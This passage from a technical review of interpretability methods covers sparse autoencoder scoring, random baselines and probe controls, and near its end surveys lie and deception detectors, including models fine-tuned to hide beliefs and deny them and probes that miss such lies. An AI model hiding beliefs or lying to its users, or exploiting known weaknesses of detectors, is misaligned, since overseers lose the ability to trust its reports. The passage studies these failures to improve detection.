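So single features became better at identifying a property, while reconstruction got worse. Scores on two tests of how well features separate concepts improved for ReLU SAEs but did not change significantly for TopK SAEs. Sarawatula and Klindt argue that the SAE with the best reconstruction at a given sparsity does not necessarily have the most interpretable features.

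They undid the whitening before computing the training error and the explained variance, so high-variance directions still counted most in both. Their experiment therefore does not test whitened FVU as a score.

Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs on whitened activations from Qwen-2.5-7B. Whitening reduced content FVU from 32% to 20% but multiplied total FVU by 2.4. They then replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions and measured the model's loss, the average penalty for wrong next-token predictions. The loss was 2.465 with the whitened SAE and 2.505 with the unwhitened one, so choosing by total FVU would have selected the SAE with the higher loss.

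Content FVU made the opposite mistake in GPT-2. Whitening lowered it slightly, from 13.7% to 13.4%, but the loss rose from 4.114 to 4.136.

This whitening was also far from complete. To avoid dividing by tiny numbers, Delisle and Tan added a ten-thousandth of PC1's variance to every component's variance. In Qwen, that is about 300 times the average variance of a content direction, so the whitening mainly shrank PC1 and left the variances of the content directions almost as unequal as before.

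### Which directions matter to the model

The argument against discarding PC1 is that the model's predictions depend on it. Delisle and Tan replaced each activation's PC1 component with its overall mean, which raised the loss from 2.6 to 8.4 in Qwen-2.5-7B and from 2.6 to 4.6 in Llama-3.1-8B. Doing this to random directions had almost no effect. Reconstructions from an SAE that ignored PC1 therefore could not replace the model's activations.

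However, the model may need very little information from PC1. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced each token's PC1 value with the mean for its position, the loss in Llama and GPT-2 hardly changed, so one number per position is enough in those models. In Qwen the loss still rose to 4.4, which means its PC1 carries information that position does not determine.

This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that removing the top ten components barely affected answers to science questions. The difference may be due to where they made the edit. They changed the last layer's activation at the final token, but massive activations are most common at the first token and have usually shrunk by the last layers.

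The argument against whitening is that it gives low-variance directions the same weight as the others, though they may be unimportant. Sarawatula and Klindt acknowledge that some of the directions they weight equally may be noise, which could waste the SAE's capacity. In a language model, such noise would be variation that later layers do not use.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the importance of low-variance directions depends on the component. They set Llama-3.1-8B's activations to zero, restored the directions from highest variance to lowest, and measured how much of the lost performance returned. Recovering 99% of it took 39% of the directions for attention outputs and 97% for the residual stream. Whitening attention outputs would therefore give most of the weight to nearly irrelevant directions, but in the residual stream the low-variance directions matter collectively.

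The right score depends on the claim. To show that a reconstruction can replace the activations, a researcher should measure the model's loss directly. Content FVU is better evidence that an SAE has captured what varies among ordinary tokens. For a claim about rare or weak features, FVUᵢ at each rank is more informative than any average because it shows where the reconstruction fails.

### Separating the model from the prompts

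Running the same text through different models can show whether a dominant PC1 comes from the model or the text. Delisle and Tan ran the same articles through Pythia-160M and three untrained copies with random weights. At the fourth layer, PC1 accounted for 93% of the variance in the trained model and 4–5% in the untrained ones. Training therefore created the dominant direction, although passage length affects its share of the variance in a test set.

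The other way is to keep the model fixed and change the text. Wang and colleagues measured effective rank in a middle layer of Qwen3-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions:

| Text | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese text on many subjects | 2,356 | 3,558 | 3,140 |
| Source code from GitHub | 2,410 | 3,495 | 2,000 |

The attention output barely changes, which points to a limit in the model. The residual stream's rank is 36% lower on code, which suggests the code prompts vary in fewer ways. A researcher who tested only on code would underestimate what the residual stream can represent.

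Massive activations could also produce part of that difference. Wang and colleagues excluded activations whose lengths were more than five standard deviations from the mean. But outliers raise the standard deviation, so this rule no longer removes them once they make up more than about 4% of tokens. Some models have massive activations at line breaks and punctuation, which are common in code. The effect could be large, because a direction with 99.9% of the variance would cut the effective rank of an otherwise flat spectrum from 4,096 to about 490.

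A low rank measured on one dataset may reflect the model or the dataset. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) measured the effective rank of feed-forward activations on WinoGrande, a benchmark of short sentences with an ambiguous word to resolve. They found that larger models had lower ranks relative to layer width, and interpreted this as greater redundancy. But if activations on these sentences varied along only 500 directions in every model, the rank would be 25% of the width of a layer with 2,000 units and 10% of the width of one with 5,000. Repeating the measurement on broader text would show whether larger models use a smaller share of their dimensions.

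A fuller test would combine several kinds of text:

1. Draw the same number of independent passages of each kind, cut to the same length.
2. Remove outlier tokens by a rule fixed in advance, and check PC1's remaining share.
3. Subtract each kind's own mean, since differences between the means would add directions.
4. Compute the spectrum for each kind alone and for a mixture of the same total size.

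As with PR earlier, a higher rank for the mixture suggests that the prompts limited the rank, while an unchanged rank suggests that the model did. Researchers can also test attention outputs without text by passing random vectors with equal variance in every direction through W_O. Any unevenness in the output spectrum must then come from the model's weights.

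## Random and simple baselines for sparse autoencoders

Delisle and Tan's SAEs beat principal components partly because an SAE can use different directions for each token. A dictionary of random directions can too, so to find out what training adds, researchers have scored SAEs that could not have learned the structure in question.

### Artificial data with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first made artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and added up about 20 of them for each activation:

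x = Σ bᵢ cᵢ fᵢ

Here fᵢ is the direction of feature i, bᵢ is 1 with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is a random strength, usually close to 1. They trained four SAE designs with 3,200 features, about 20 of them active at a time, to match the true number of features and the true sparsity. To measure recovery, they took the cosine similarity between each true feature and the closest learned direction.

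In the more realistic version of the data, some features were common and others very rare. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK, which activates exactly 20 features for every input, recovered 43% of the true features. The other three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka), which let that number vary between inputs, recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common features.

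The gap arises because a feature's contribution to the variance, and so to the training error, is roughly proportional to how often it occurs. The probabilities ran from about 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 16, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The most common fraction q of the features then contributes about

1 − 10^(−4.3q)

of the variance. The most common 8% contribute 55%, and the rarest half contribute less than 1%. An SAE can miss thousands of rare features at almost no cost to its score.

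Three designs also failed when every feature was equally common, so frequency is not the whole explanation. They explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, while TopK recovered 99.9%. A rough calculation shows that random directions can explain nearly as much variance. Suppose there are 3,200 random directions unrelated to the data, and each activation is rebuilt from the 20 closest to it, with each direction weighted by its cosine with the activation and the sum scaled by one common factor. This explains about s/(1 + s) of the variance, where s is the sum of the 20 squared cosines. In 100 dimensions, s is about 1.6, so random directions explain roughly 60%. In 1,000 dimensions, they would explain about 14%.

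Explained variance can still be useful for ranking designs. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active features, explained variance ranked the four designs in the same order as recovery did.

### Freezing part of the SAE

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on real activations from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Each SAE had 73,728 features. In three baselines, they kept one part of the SAE at or near its random starting values:

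- In the *frozen decoder*, the feature directions stay random. Training adjusts only which inputs activate each feature, and how strongly.
- In the *soft-frozen decoder*, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- In the *frozen encoder*, the projections that determine when a feature is active stay random. Training adjusts only the activation threshold and the feature directions.

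They compared the SAEs on reconstruction and three other measures. To measure interpretability, one language model describes a feature from passages that activate it strongly, and another uses the description to predict which of 100 passages activate it. Sparse probing measures how well the single most relevant feature identifies a property. In causal editing, the researcher copies some feature values from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris". Ideally, the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the city's language. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving the others unchanged.

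| BatchTopK SAE, 160 active features | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs. The best baseline on each measure scored 0.87 against the trained SAE's 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The frozen decoder that scored 0.69 on probing scored only 0.55 on causal editing, so no single baseline matched the trained SAE on all three measures.

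The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start, but it can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to that start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has practically no chance of starting with a cosine of at least 0.8 to any given feature, but this doesn't rule out learning a partial match. When they raised the required cosine to 0.95, the causal editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68, and it fell to 0.56 when the same random starting directions were frozen completely. What the directions learn seems to matter for this measure.

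Interpretability and probing depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. The frozen encoder is therefore the most relevant baseline for both, and trained SAEs clearly beat it. Only about 30% of features in the frozen-encoder baseline scored above 0.7 on interpretability, while those in trained SAEs averaged 0.90.

Its probing score of 0.64 is still well above the 0.50 expected from guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since some of its many features will match a concept by chance. A narrow test set also makes random features look better, because chance matches are closer when activations vary along fewer dimensions. The best of 73,728 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.09 with the direction that separates two classes if activations varied equally along all 2,304 dimensions, and about 0.55 if they varied equally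 along only 50.

Causal editing could hardly have separated good SAEs from useless ones in a later layer of Gemma and a middle layer of Llama-3-8B. An edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5, because it fails on the target fact and leaves every other fact alone. Even the fully trained SAEs in those layers scored only 0.51 to 0.53. One frozen SAE for Llama scored 0.485, although it explained none of the variance and did no better than chance at probing.

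Across the three layers, trained SAEs scored significantly higher than frozen ones in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 of probing, and 20 of 30 of causal editing. Each comparison used three training runs per SAE, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

When a baseline matches a trained SAE on a measure, that measure cannot distinguish them on those data, but the trained SAE may still have found more features. In the artificial data, TopK and BatchTopK both explained about 71% of the variance, although TopK recovered about five times as many true features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluations rather than a rejection of SAEs. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE design and comparing the SAE with them on each measure separately.

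### Language models with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained the SAEs normally but randomised the language model. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version had the weights from before training. In others, each trained weight matrix was replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and the trained token embeddings were either kept or replaced. In a control, the trained model received newly sampled noise instead of each token's embedding.

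Explained variance was often similar for the trained and randomised models. Interpretability, measured by asking a language model whether marked tokens fitted a feature's description, was often similar too. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained versions.

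The trained and randomised models did differ in how many different tokens activated each feature. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of a feature's activation over tokens. Entropy rose with depth in the trained model, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. It was generally lower in the randomised models and did not rise in this way, because many features were active on only one or a few tokens. A feature that is active only on the word "the" is easy to describe, and a random network preserves enough information about its input to produce one.

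The control also had high entropy, because its noise was unrelated to the tokens and its features were therefore spread over many of them. High entropy is thus not enough by itself. Only the trained model combined rising entropy with good interpretability scores.

SAEs for trained and untrained models may also have similar explained variance but capture different content. Delisle and Tan found that trained Pythia-160M has a dominant first principal component, while untrained copies do not. An SAE for the trained model can get most of its explained variance from that one direction, so comparing content variance might separate the models better.

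Another common measure, the language model's loss when SAE reconstructions replace its activations, is not useful for a random model, which predicts the next token badly with or without the SAE.

Heap and colleagues cite two earlier studies that did distinguish trained from random models. One used interpretability scores on one-layer transformers, and the other looked for meaningful structure in models of chess games. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because useful chess concepts need not be rare. In text, a rare word often corresponds to a specific concept, so even raw text has sparse, describable features.

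### One cluster for each activation

An even simpler baseline replaces each activation with the average of its cluster. The *k-means* algorithm finds the clusters by repeatedly assigning each activation to the nearest of a fixed number of centres and moving each centre to the average of the activations assigned to it. The result is like an SAE with one active feature of fixed strength for each activation.

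In an informal experiment on two layers of Pythia-70M, k-means with about 4,000 or 16,000 clusters explained 72–87% of the variance. Basic ReLU SAEs scored about the same, and better SAEs often exceeded 90%. In the first version of the results, clustering scored as high as 90%, mainly because explained variance was defined differently for clustering than for the SAEs. This made clustering look as good as SAEs with more than 100 active features.

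The corrected range is still remarkable for so little information. Choosing one of 16,384 clusters takes 14 bits. If the activations were Gaussian with equal variance in all 512 dimensions, no 14-bit description could explain more than

1 − 2^(−2 × 14/512) ≈ 4%

of the variance. The high score therefore comes from the data, whose variance must be concentrated in a few directions, in tight groups, or both. It is a real example of the lookup table described earlier. An SAE that explains 85% of the variance on such data may have done little more than identify which group an activation belongs to. It may also have found a useful breakdown within each group, which explained variance alone can't show.

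### A lower error with worse recovery

A simple method can reconstruct data better than a more informative one. In *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026) constructed data for which they could calculate this exactly.

Two hidden factors influence each data point, each along its own direction. The first factor adds variance along its direction, so PCA can find it. The second is uncorrelated with the first but depends on it. For example, it might be high whenever the first is far from zero, whether positive or negative. The data are rescaled to give the second factor's direction the same variance as ordinary noise, so the covariance matrix does not reveal that direction.

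Conde Mendes and colleagues compared autoencoders with a single hidden unit. A linear one is equivalent to PCA and learns only the visible direction. With a suitable nonlinearity, such as ReLU, the unit can learn a direction that partly aligns with both factors, but the autoencoder's error on new data is higher.

Suppose, for example, that the variance is 4 along the visible direction and 1 along every other direction, including the hidden one. A unit pointing along the visible direction can reduce the error by 4, while one pointing halfway between the two can reduce it by at most 2.5, whatever nonlinearity it uses. Choosing by reconstruction error would therefore select the first unit, which has learned nothing about the hidden factor. Using each unit to predict a label that depends on that factor would reveal the difference, because the first unit would do no better than chance.

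The result depends on the nonlinearity, since a purely quadratic unit recovers neither factor. The model is proof that error and recovery can disagree, but because the data are artificial and each network has only one unit, it doesn't show how often they do in practice.

### Text unlike the training data

A trained SAE may also have learned real structure that is specific to its training text. In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs and *transcoders*, which are similar networks that predict an MLP's output from its input. They used three unfamiliar kinds of text: web pages published after the language model's training data ended, financial filings, and prompts designed to induce hallucinations.

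They compare the r leading directions of the new activations with the r leading directions of the dictionary. If P_new and P_dict project onto the two sets, the gap between them is

Δ = ‖P_new − P_dict‖, with Δ² = 2 Σ(1 − pᵢ), summed over i = 1 to r

where pᵢ is the fraction of the new text's ith direction that lies within the dictionary's leading directions. Half of Δ² is therefore the number of directions the dictionary misses, counting partial misses as fractions. Lim and colleagues prove that the extra error from projecting new activations onto the dictionary's directions, instead of the best r directions, lies between

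(λᵣ − λᵣ₊₁)/2 · Δ² and (λ₁ − λ_d)/2 · Δ²

Here the λs are the eigenvalues of the new activations' uncentered second-moment matrix. The upper limit is not very informative when λ₁ is very large, as it is in many language models.

To adapt a dictionary, Lim and colleagues rotate it into the leading directions of about 2,000 new activations. They then refit the individual feature directions by regression, leaving the encoder unchanged. Their main test removes the 32 most important features and measures how far the model's score for its prediction drops. A larger drop means that the features mattered more to the output. For a GPT-2 transcoder on the hallucination prompts, the results were:

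| Dictionary | Gap (Δ) | Directions missed (Δ²/2) | Drop after removing features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.63 | 29 | 0.74 |
| Rotated only | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Refitted only | 5.88 | 17 | 0.85 |
| Rotated and refitted | 1.59 | 1.3 | 0.96 |

Rotation alone closed the coverage gap completely but made the explanations worse. Refitting alone improved the explanations, even though it left more than half of the missed directions uncovered. A dictionary can therefore cover a test set completely and still describe it badly, because each feature must also point the right way when it is active.

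Replacing the original outputs with reconstructions changed GPT-2's loss by 0.047 before the full adaptation and by 0.0014 after it. Retraining the transcoder from scratch on the new kind of text increased this change to 0.276, so more training on unfamiliar text does not always help. For a public SAE on Llama-3.1-8B, adaptation reduced the change in loss by only 8%, from 0.065 to 0.060.

Refitting a dictionary might also improve its scores on ordinary text. To attribute the improvement to unfamiliar text, a researcher would need to refit the dictionary on the same number of ordinary activations and compare the gains.

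### Rebuilding activations from descriptions

Natural language autoencoders use a written description in place of the SAE's code, and their FVE already includes the mean as a baseline. A summary of the text is a more demanding baseline. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start training with summaries that Claude writes from the text without access to the activations, and this stage typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

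*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) uses Qwen2.5-7B to test how much the truth of those first descriptions matters. With normal descriptions, FVE was 0.61 after the first stage and 0.70 at the end. In another run, Claude was told to make every statement false. FVE was 0.33 after the first stage but reached 0.68 at the end, even though 99.3% of the final claims were implausible given the text.

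A small part of the description probably accounts for most of the FVE. Claude was told to make every statement false, but it almost always quoted the last words of the text correctly. A version trained only on the paragraph about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67. On these data, an FVE near 0.7 therefore can't distinguish a full and accurate description from one that mainly identifies the last token. The false claims may also contribute, since they often stay close to the topic and the reconstructor could learn to decode them.

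Another control, *shuffled descriptions*, rebuilds an activation from the description of a different text, as in *Exploring generalization in NLAs*. A description that beats this baseline contains information about its own text as well as about the layer in general. With FVE, the shuffled baseline is easier to beat than the mean, because a reconstruction from an unrelated text has an expected error at least as large as the mean's. The control is more useful for cosine similarity, which can be high for unrelated texts if all activations share a large average.

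A researcher could test whether a sparse autoencoder captures more than the topic by comparing its fraction of variance explained (FVE) with that of a lookup table that stores one average activation for each topic.

Truthfulness should be measured separately from FVE. In the normal Qwen run, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% after the first stage to 7.6% at the end, while FVE rose. The version that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE of 0.61, but 64% of its claims about a text's theme and 24% of its claims about details were plausible.

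## Control labels and new datasets for probes

A probe predicts a single property of an activation, such as whether a statement is true, so it needs even less information than a reconstruction to score well. If the activations have more dimensions than there are examples, a linear probe can fit any labels, including random ones. If the test set is narrow, the label may line up with a leading direction such as topic or template. The probe can then do well on held-out examples without finding a general representation of the property, much as the brain decoder can score well using only a picture's category.

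### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

There are 2^p ways to label p examples yes or no. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many of these labellings a flat boundary can separate perfectly. Suppose the probe has N weights and the examples are in *general position*, meaning that any N of them are linearly independent. The number is then

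C(p, N) = 2 Σ binom(p − 1, i), summed over i = 0 to N − 1

where binom(p − 1, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from p − 1.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds one point at a time. Every separable labelling of the old points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if a separating boundary can pass exactly through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a point uses up one dimension, so this happens for C(p, N − 1) labellings, and

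C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1)

When the number of examples, p, is no larger than the number of weights, N, the probe can fit all 2^p labellings. A linear probe on 4,096-dimensional activations has 4,097 weights, including the offset b, so it can fit all 2^200 (about 1.6 × 10^60) labellings of 200 examples. Its training accuracy of 100% is therefore not evidence that the activations encode the labelled property. When p is 2N, the probe can fit exactly half of the labellings. If the 200 activations varied along only 99 directions, the probe would have 100 useful weights and could fit half of the labellings. With 49 directions, it could fit fewer than one in a trillion.

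Cover also asked when the training examples determine how to classify a new point. If there are no more examples than dimensions, they never do, because boundaries that classify every example correctly can put the new point on either side. For randomly chosen separable labels in 4,096 dimensions, Cover's formula implies that about 45,000 examples are needed before only one new point in ten is ambiguous. Real probes need fewer, because examples of one category can cluster together and training methods tend to place the boundary midway between categories. Cover set both effects aside. Activations can also fail to be in general position. For example, two may be identical, and no probe can then give them different labels. Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi (2020), in *Counting the learnable functions of geometrically structured data*, note that Cover's approach has proved hard to extend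 to data with such structure.

A probe trained on random labels averages 50% accuracy on independent held-out examples, however many dimensions it has. High dimension inflates a held-out score only when test examples have near-copies in the training set. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes a control that fine-tuned two models on random data splits, so a probe should have had difficulty telling them apart. The probe's AUROC was close to 1.0 because near-identical activations appeared in both its training and test sets. Putting each cluster of duplicates entirely in one set removed the leak.

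Leakage can also lower a score. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), each example had a near-copy with the opposite label. A random split gave 24% accuracy at one layer, far below chance, whereas keeping each pair on the same side of the split gave 56%.

### Counting groupings to measure dimension

Neuroscientists have used separability to estimate how many dimensions a population of neurons uses. One study used recordings from 237 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys that had to remember two objects and their order. The first object was one of four, the second was one of the remaining three, and the memory test was either recognition or recall, which makes 24 conditions.

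Those conditions can be split into two groups in 2^24 ways, or about 16.8 million. For a given grouping, the researchers trained a linear classifier to give one output for every trial in one group and the other output for the rest, and tested it on held-out trials. From this they estimated N_c, the number of groupings that a linear readout can decode, and defined the dimension as

d = log₂ N_c

During the delay after the second object, the number of dimensions, d, approached its maximum of 24. To study populations of more than 237 neurons, the researchers added artificial neurons made by relabelling the objects in recorded responses. Simulated neurons that each responded to only one aspect of the task gave fewer than eight dimensions.

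They then compared correct and error trials in the recall task, which had 12 conditions, using 121 neurons. The dimension was close to 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials. Yet a decoder identified both objects just as accurately on the error trials. Accurate decoding of two properties therefore did not show that many other groupings of the conditions could no longer be decoded.

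Since there are only 2^c groupings of c conditions, d can't exceed c. Like the task-complexity bound, this limit comes from the experiment, so a result of 24 out of 24 doesn't show how many dimensions a richer task would reveal. For prompts from 20 templates, with one condition per template, d could not exceed 20.

Below the cap, d is also not a literal count of directions. By Cover's formula, a readout with eight weights can split 24 points in general position into 781,312 groupings, which gives a d of 19.6 (the base-2 logarithm). The measure is safer for comparing recordings with the same conditions. Even then, practice matters, since *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* found that dimensionality fell as monkeys learned a single task.

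### Random labels for every word

Language researchers had the opposite worry, that a probe might learn the task even if the representation only identifies each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training a second probe on labels with no linguistic meaning. For part-of-speech tagging, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can learn this *control task* only by memorising words. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

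They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, with about 40,000 training sentences:

| Probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and over 21 points on random tags. Its high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the layer represents grammar in an accessible form. Limiting the probe to ten hidden units recovered much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably help.

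Two later papers criticise the design of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but always has the same tag in the control task. Pure memorisation is therefore the best way to solve the control task, which makes that task a poor match for real part-of-speech tagging.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the premise that control accuracy depends only on the probe. When the experimenters replaced the trained language model with a random one, control accuracy dropped substantially, so it also depends on the representation. This affects comparisons between layers. Hewitt and Liang found higher selectivity in ELMo's second layer than in its first (31.4 against 26.0), although the second layer's accuracy on the real task was slightly lower. They suggest this may be because word identity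 is easier to read from the first layer.

Despite the objections, control labels still have a more modest use in measuring how much a specific shortcut could contribute to a probe's score. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to probes that predict success from activations at different positions in a model's written reasoning. A probe could score well by inferring the position and predicting its usual success rate. To test for this, one control gives each position a fixed random label. A second shuffles the real labels among the activations at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks the link to individual questions. All 50 probes beat the second control, so position alone can't explain their scores. The average AUROC gap was 0.28 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.26 on a 7-billion-parameter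 Qwen model.

### Probes tested on other datasets

Control labels require someone to guess the shortcut, but testing the probe on a dataset built by different people, or for a different purpose, can expose shortcuts that nobody thought of.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. On held-out prompts from the same datasets, accuracy was above 98%. They then tested the probes on one new set of harmless prompts, Dolly, and two new sets of harmful ones, HarmBench and AdvBench. The accuracy of a probe on Llama-3.1-70B fell from 99.4% to 0.5% on HarmBench and 0.4% on AdvBench.

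Each new test set contains only one class, so a score near zero could mean that the probe still ranks prompts correctly but has its threshold in the wrong place. The Dolly result makes that unlikely, because the same probe scored 94.6% there. It flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, about ten times the rate at which it flagged harmful ones.

A simple classifier based on word counts also usually reached over 95% accuracy on the original datasets. To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content but keep the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63–92% of the rewritten prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions of two datasets, accuracy rose to 83–100%. The probes had evidently learned the phrasing of the harmful datasets. The model may still represent harmfulness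 in directions that weren't needed to classify this training data.

Truth probes transfer well to some kinds of statements and poorly to others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) introduced five datasets of true and false statements, with about 1,200 statements each on definitions, empirical facts, logic and fiction, and 4,000 on ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on the type of truth they were trained on and transferred well to the other four. Their AUROC was only about 0.55 on *sycophantic lying*, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. It was no higher when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that true statements broke the instruction. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so there are directions that work across these domains, but training on a narrow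 dataset did not find them.

Ying and colleagues could explain the transfer scores from the spectrum of the test data. Comparing probes by the ordinary cosine between their weight vectors explained 56% of the variation in transfer. Weighting the comparison by the test covariance Σ explained 98%:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

This quantity is the correlation between the two probes' outputs on the test examples. The data had an effective dimensionality below 100 in a space of 8,192 dimensions, so the probes' weights could differ along thousands of directions without changing any prediction. The formula is less useful for forecasting than one would expect from the 98%, because applying it requires a probe already trained on the new dataset.

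### When the prompt gives away the answer

A probe for lying can fail when lies and honest answers differ in their instructions rather than in the statements themselves. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models. Half came from the ordinary assistant and half from 15 personas, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, that deny established facts. They tested eight earlier probes and counted an answer as false if it contradicted what the ordinary assistant would say.

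In the first test, the system prompt alone reveals the label. In the second, the truthful answer and the false answer both follow the persona's prompt. In another test, the prompt tells the model to put the answer to "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets, so it is true but disobeys the instruction. The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data of the probe | Different prompts | Shared persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
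|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Honest or deceptive answers, then "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Facts, plus questions where the prompt demands the wrong answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

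The first four rows have similar scores in the first column. The two probes whose scores collapsed under a shared prompt were trained on data in which the instructions predicted the label. That may explain the collapse, but sharing the persona's prompt also makes the truthful answer disobedient and unlikely, which could have contributed. The last row is a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues, who added training examples that separate truth from obedience and from likelihood. Its perfect score on the third test is unsurprising, but its improvement on personas suggests that the extra examples helped more generally.

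They acknowledge that their confounder tests are incomplete. On Gemma 4, a newer model, the probe that relies on "Did you lie?" passed all three tests almost perfectly but still scored 0.171 with the shared persona prompt.

All these lies followed from a prompt. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, also tested detectors on 13 models fine-tuned to hide something. One model, trained to believe that its user was female, used feminine French grammar for the user but denied knowing the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues checked the models' written reasoning for the hidden beliefs. Three detectors, two of them activation probes, had median balanced accuracies of 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies by the original models and 0.50–0.65 on the trained lies, where 0.50 is chance.

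They also replicated an earlier deception probe that had reportedly caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. Correcting a discrepancy in how the released code set the threshold reduced the share of lies caught to 73.2%, so even a headline result on familiar data can depend on implementation details.

Some probes remain accurate under stricter tests. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes detected errors almost perfectly, and keeping all variants of a problem in one fold changed the AUROC by at most 0.003 in five models. Probes trained on four types of error detected a fifth type with an AUROC above 0.91.

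Testing a probe on held-out topics can't rule out that it learned a template shared by all of them. *Rift* (2026) reports perfect transfer of a deception probe between geography, science and history, with 12 facts in each. But every domain used the same template for eliciting lies, and *Rift* warns that the probe may have learned the template.

### Accuracy against the number of components

Transfer tests show that a probe has failed but not which directions caused the failure. To look for those directions, a researcher can train probes on the first k principal components and plot accuracy against k.

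The curve sometimes flattens early. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) found that a simple probe based on the difference between class averages did about as well on the first 64 components as on the full space. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the best accuracy for each property changed by at most five percentage points between 4 and 64 components. An early plateau means the label lies along the dataset's high-variance directions. Topic and template are also most likely to lie along those directions, so a plateau is a reason to run more controls.

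In other cases the leading components contain almost no information about the label. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, found models in which two components accounted for 98% of the variance. A probe for the language of a text did little better than chance using those two components and was almost perfect using the rest.

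The component that best classifies statements can also differ between token positions within a single dataset. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) took the differences between activations for paired positive and negative answers and classified statements using one component of those differences at a time. For statements about cities, the first component was 99% accurate at the answer token but only 51% accurate at the full stop, where the second component was 97% accurate.

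For transfer, Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, show that the choice of components matters more than their variance. They trained deception probes for Llama-3.1-8B on role-playing scenarios and tested them on three other datasets:

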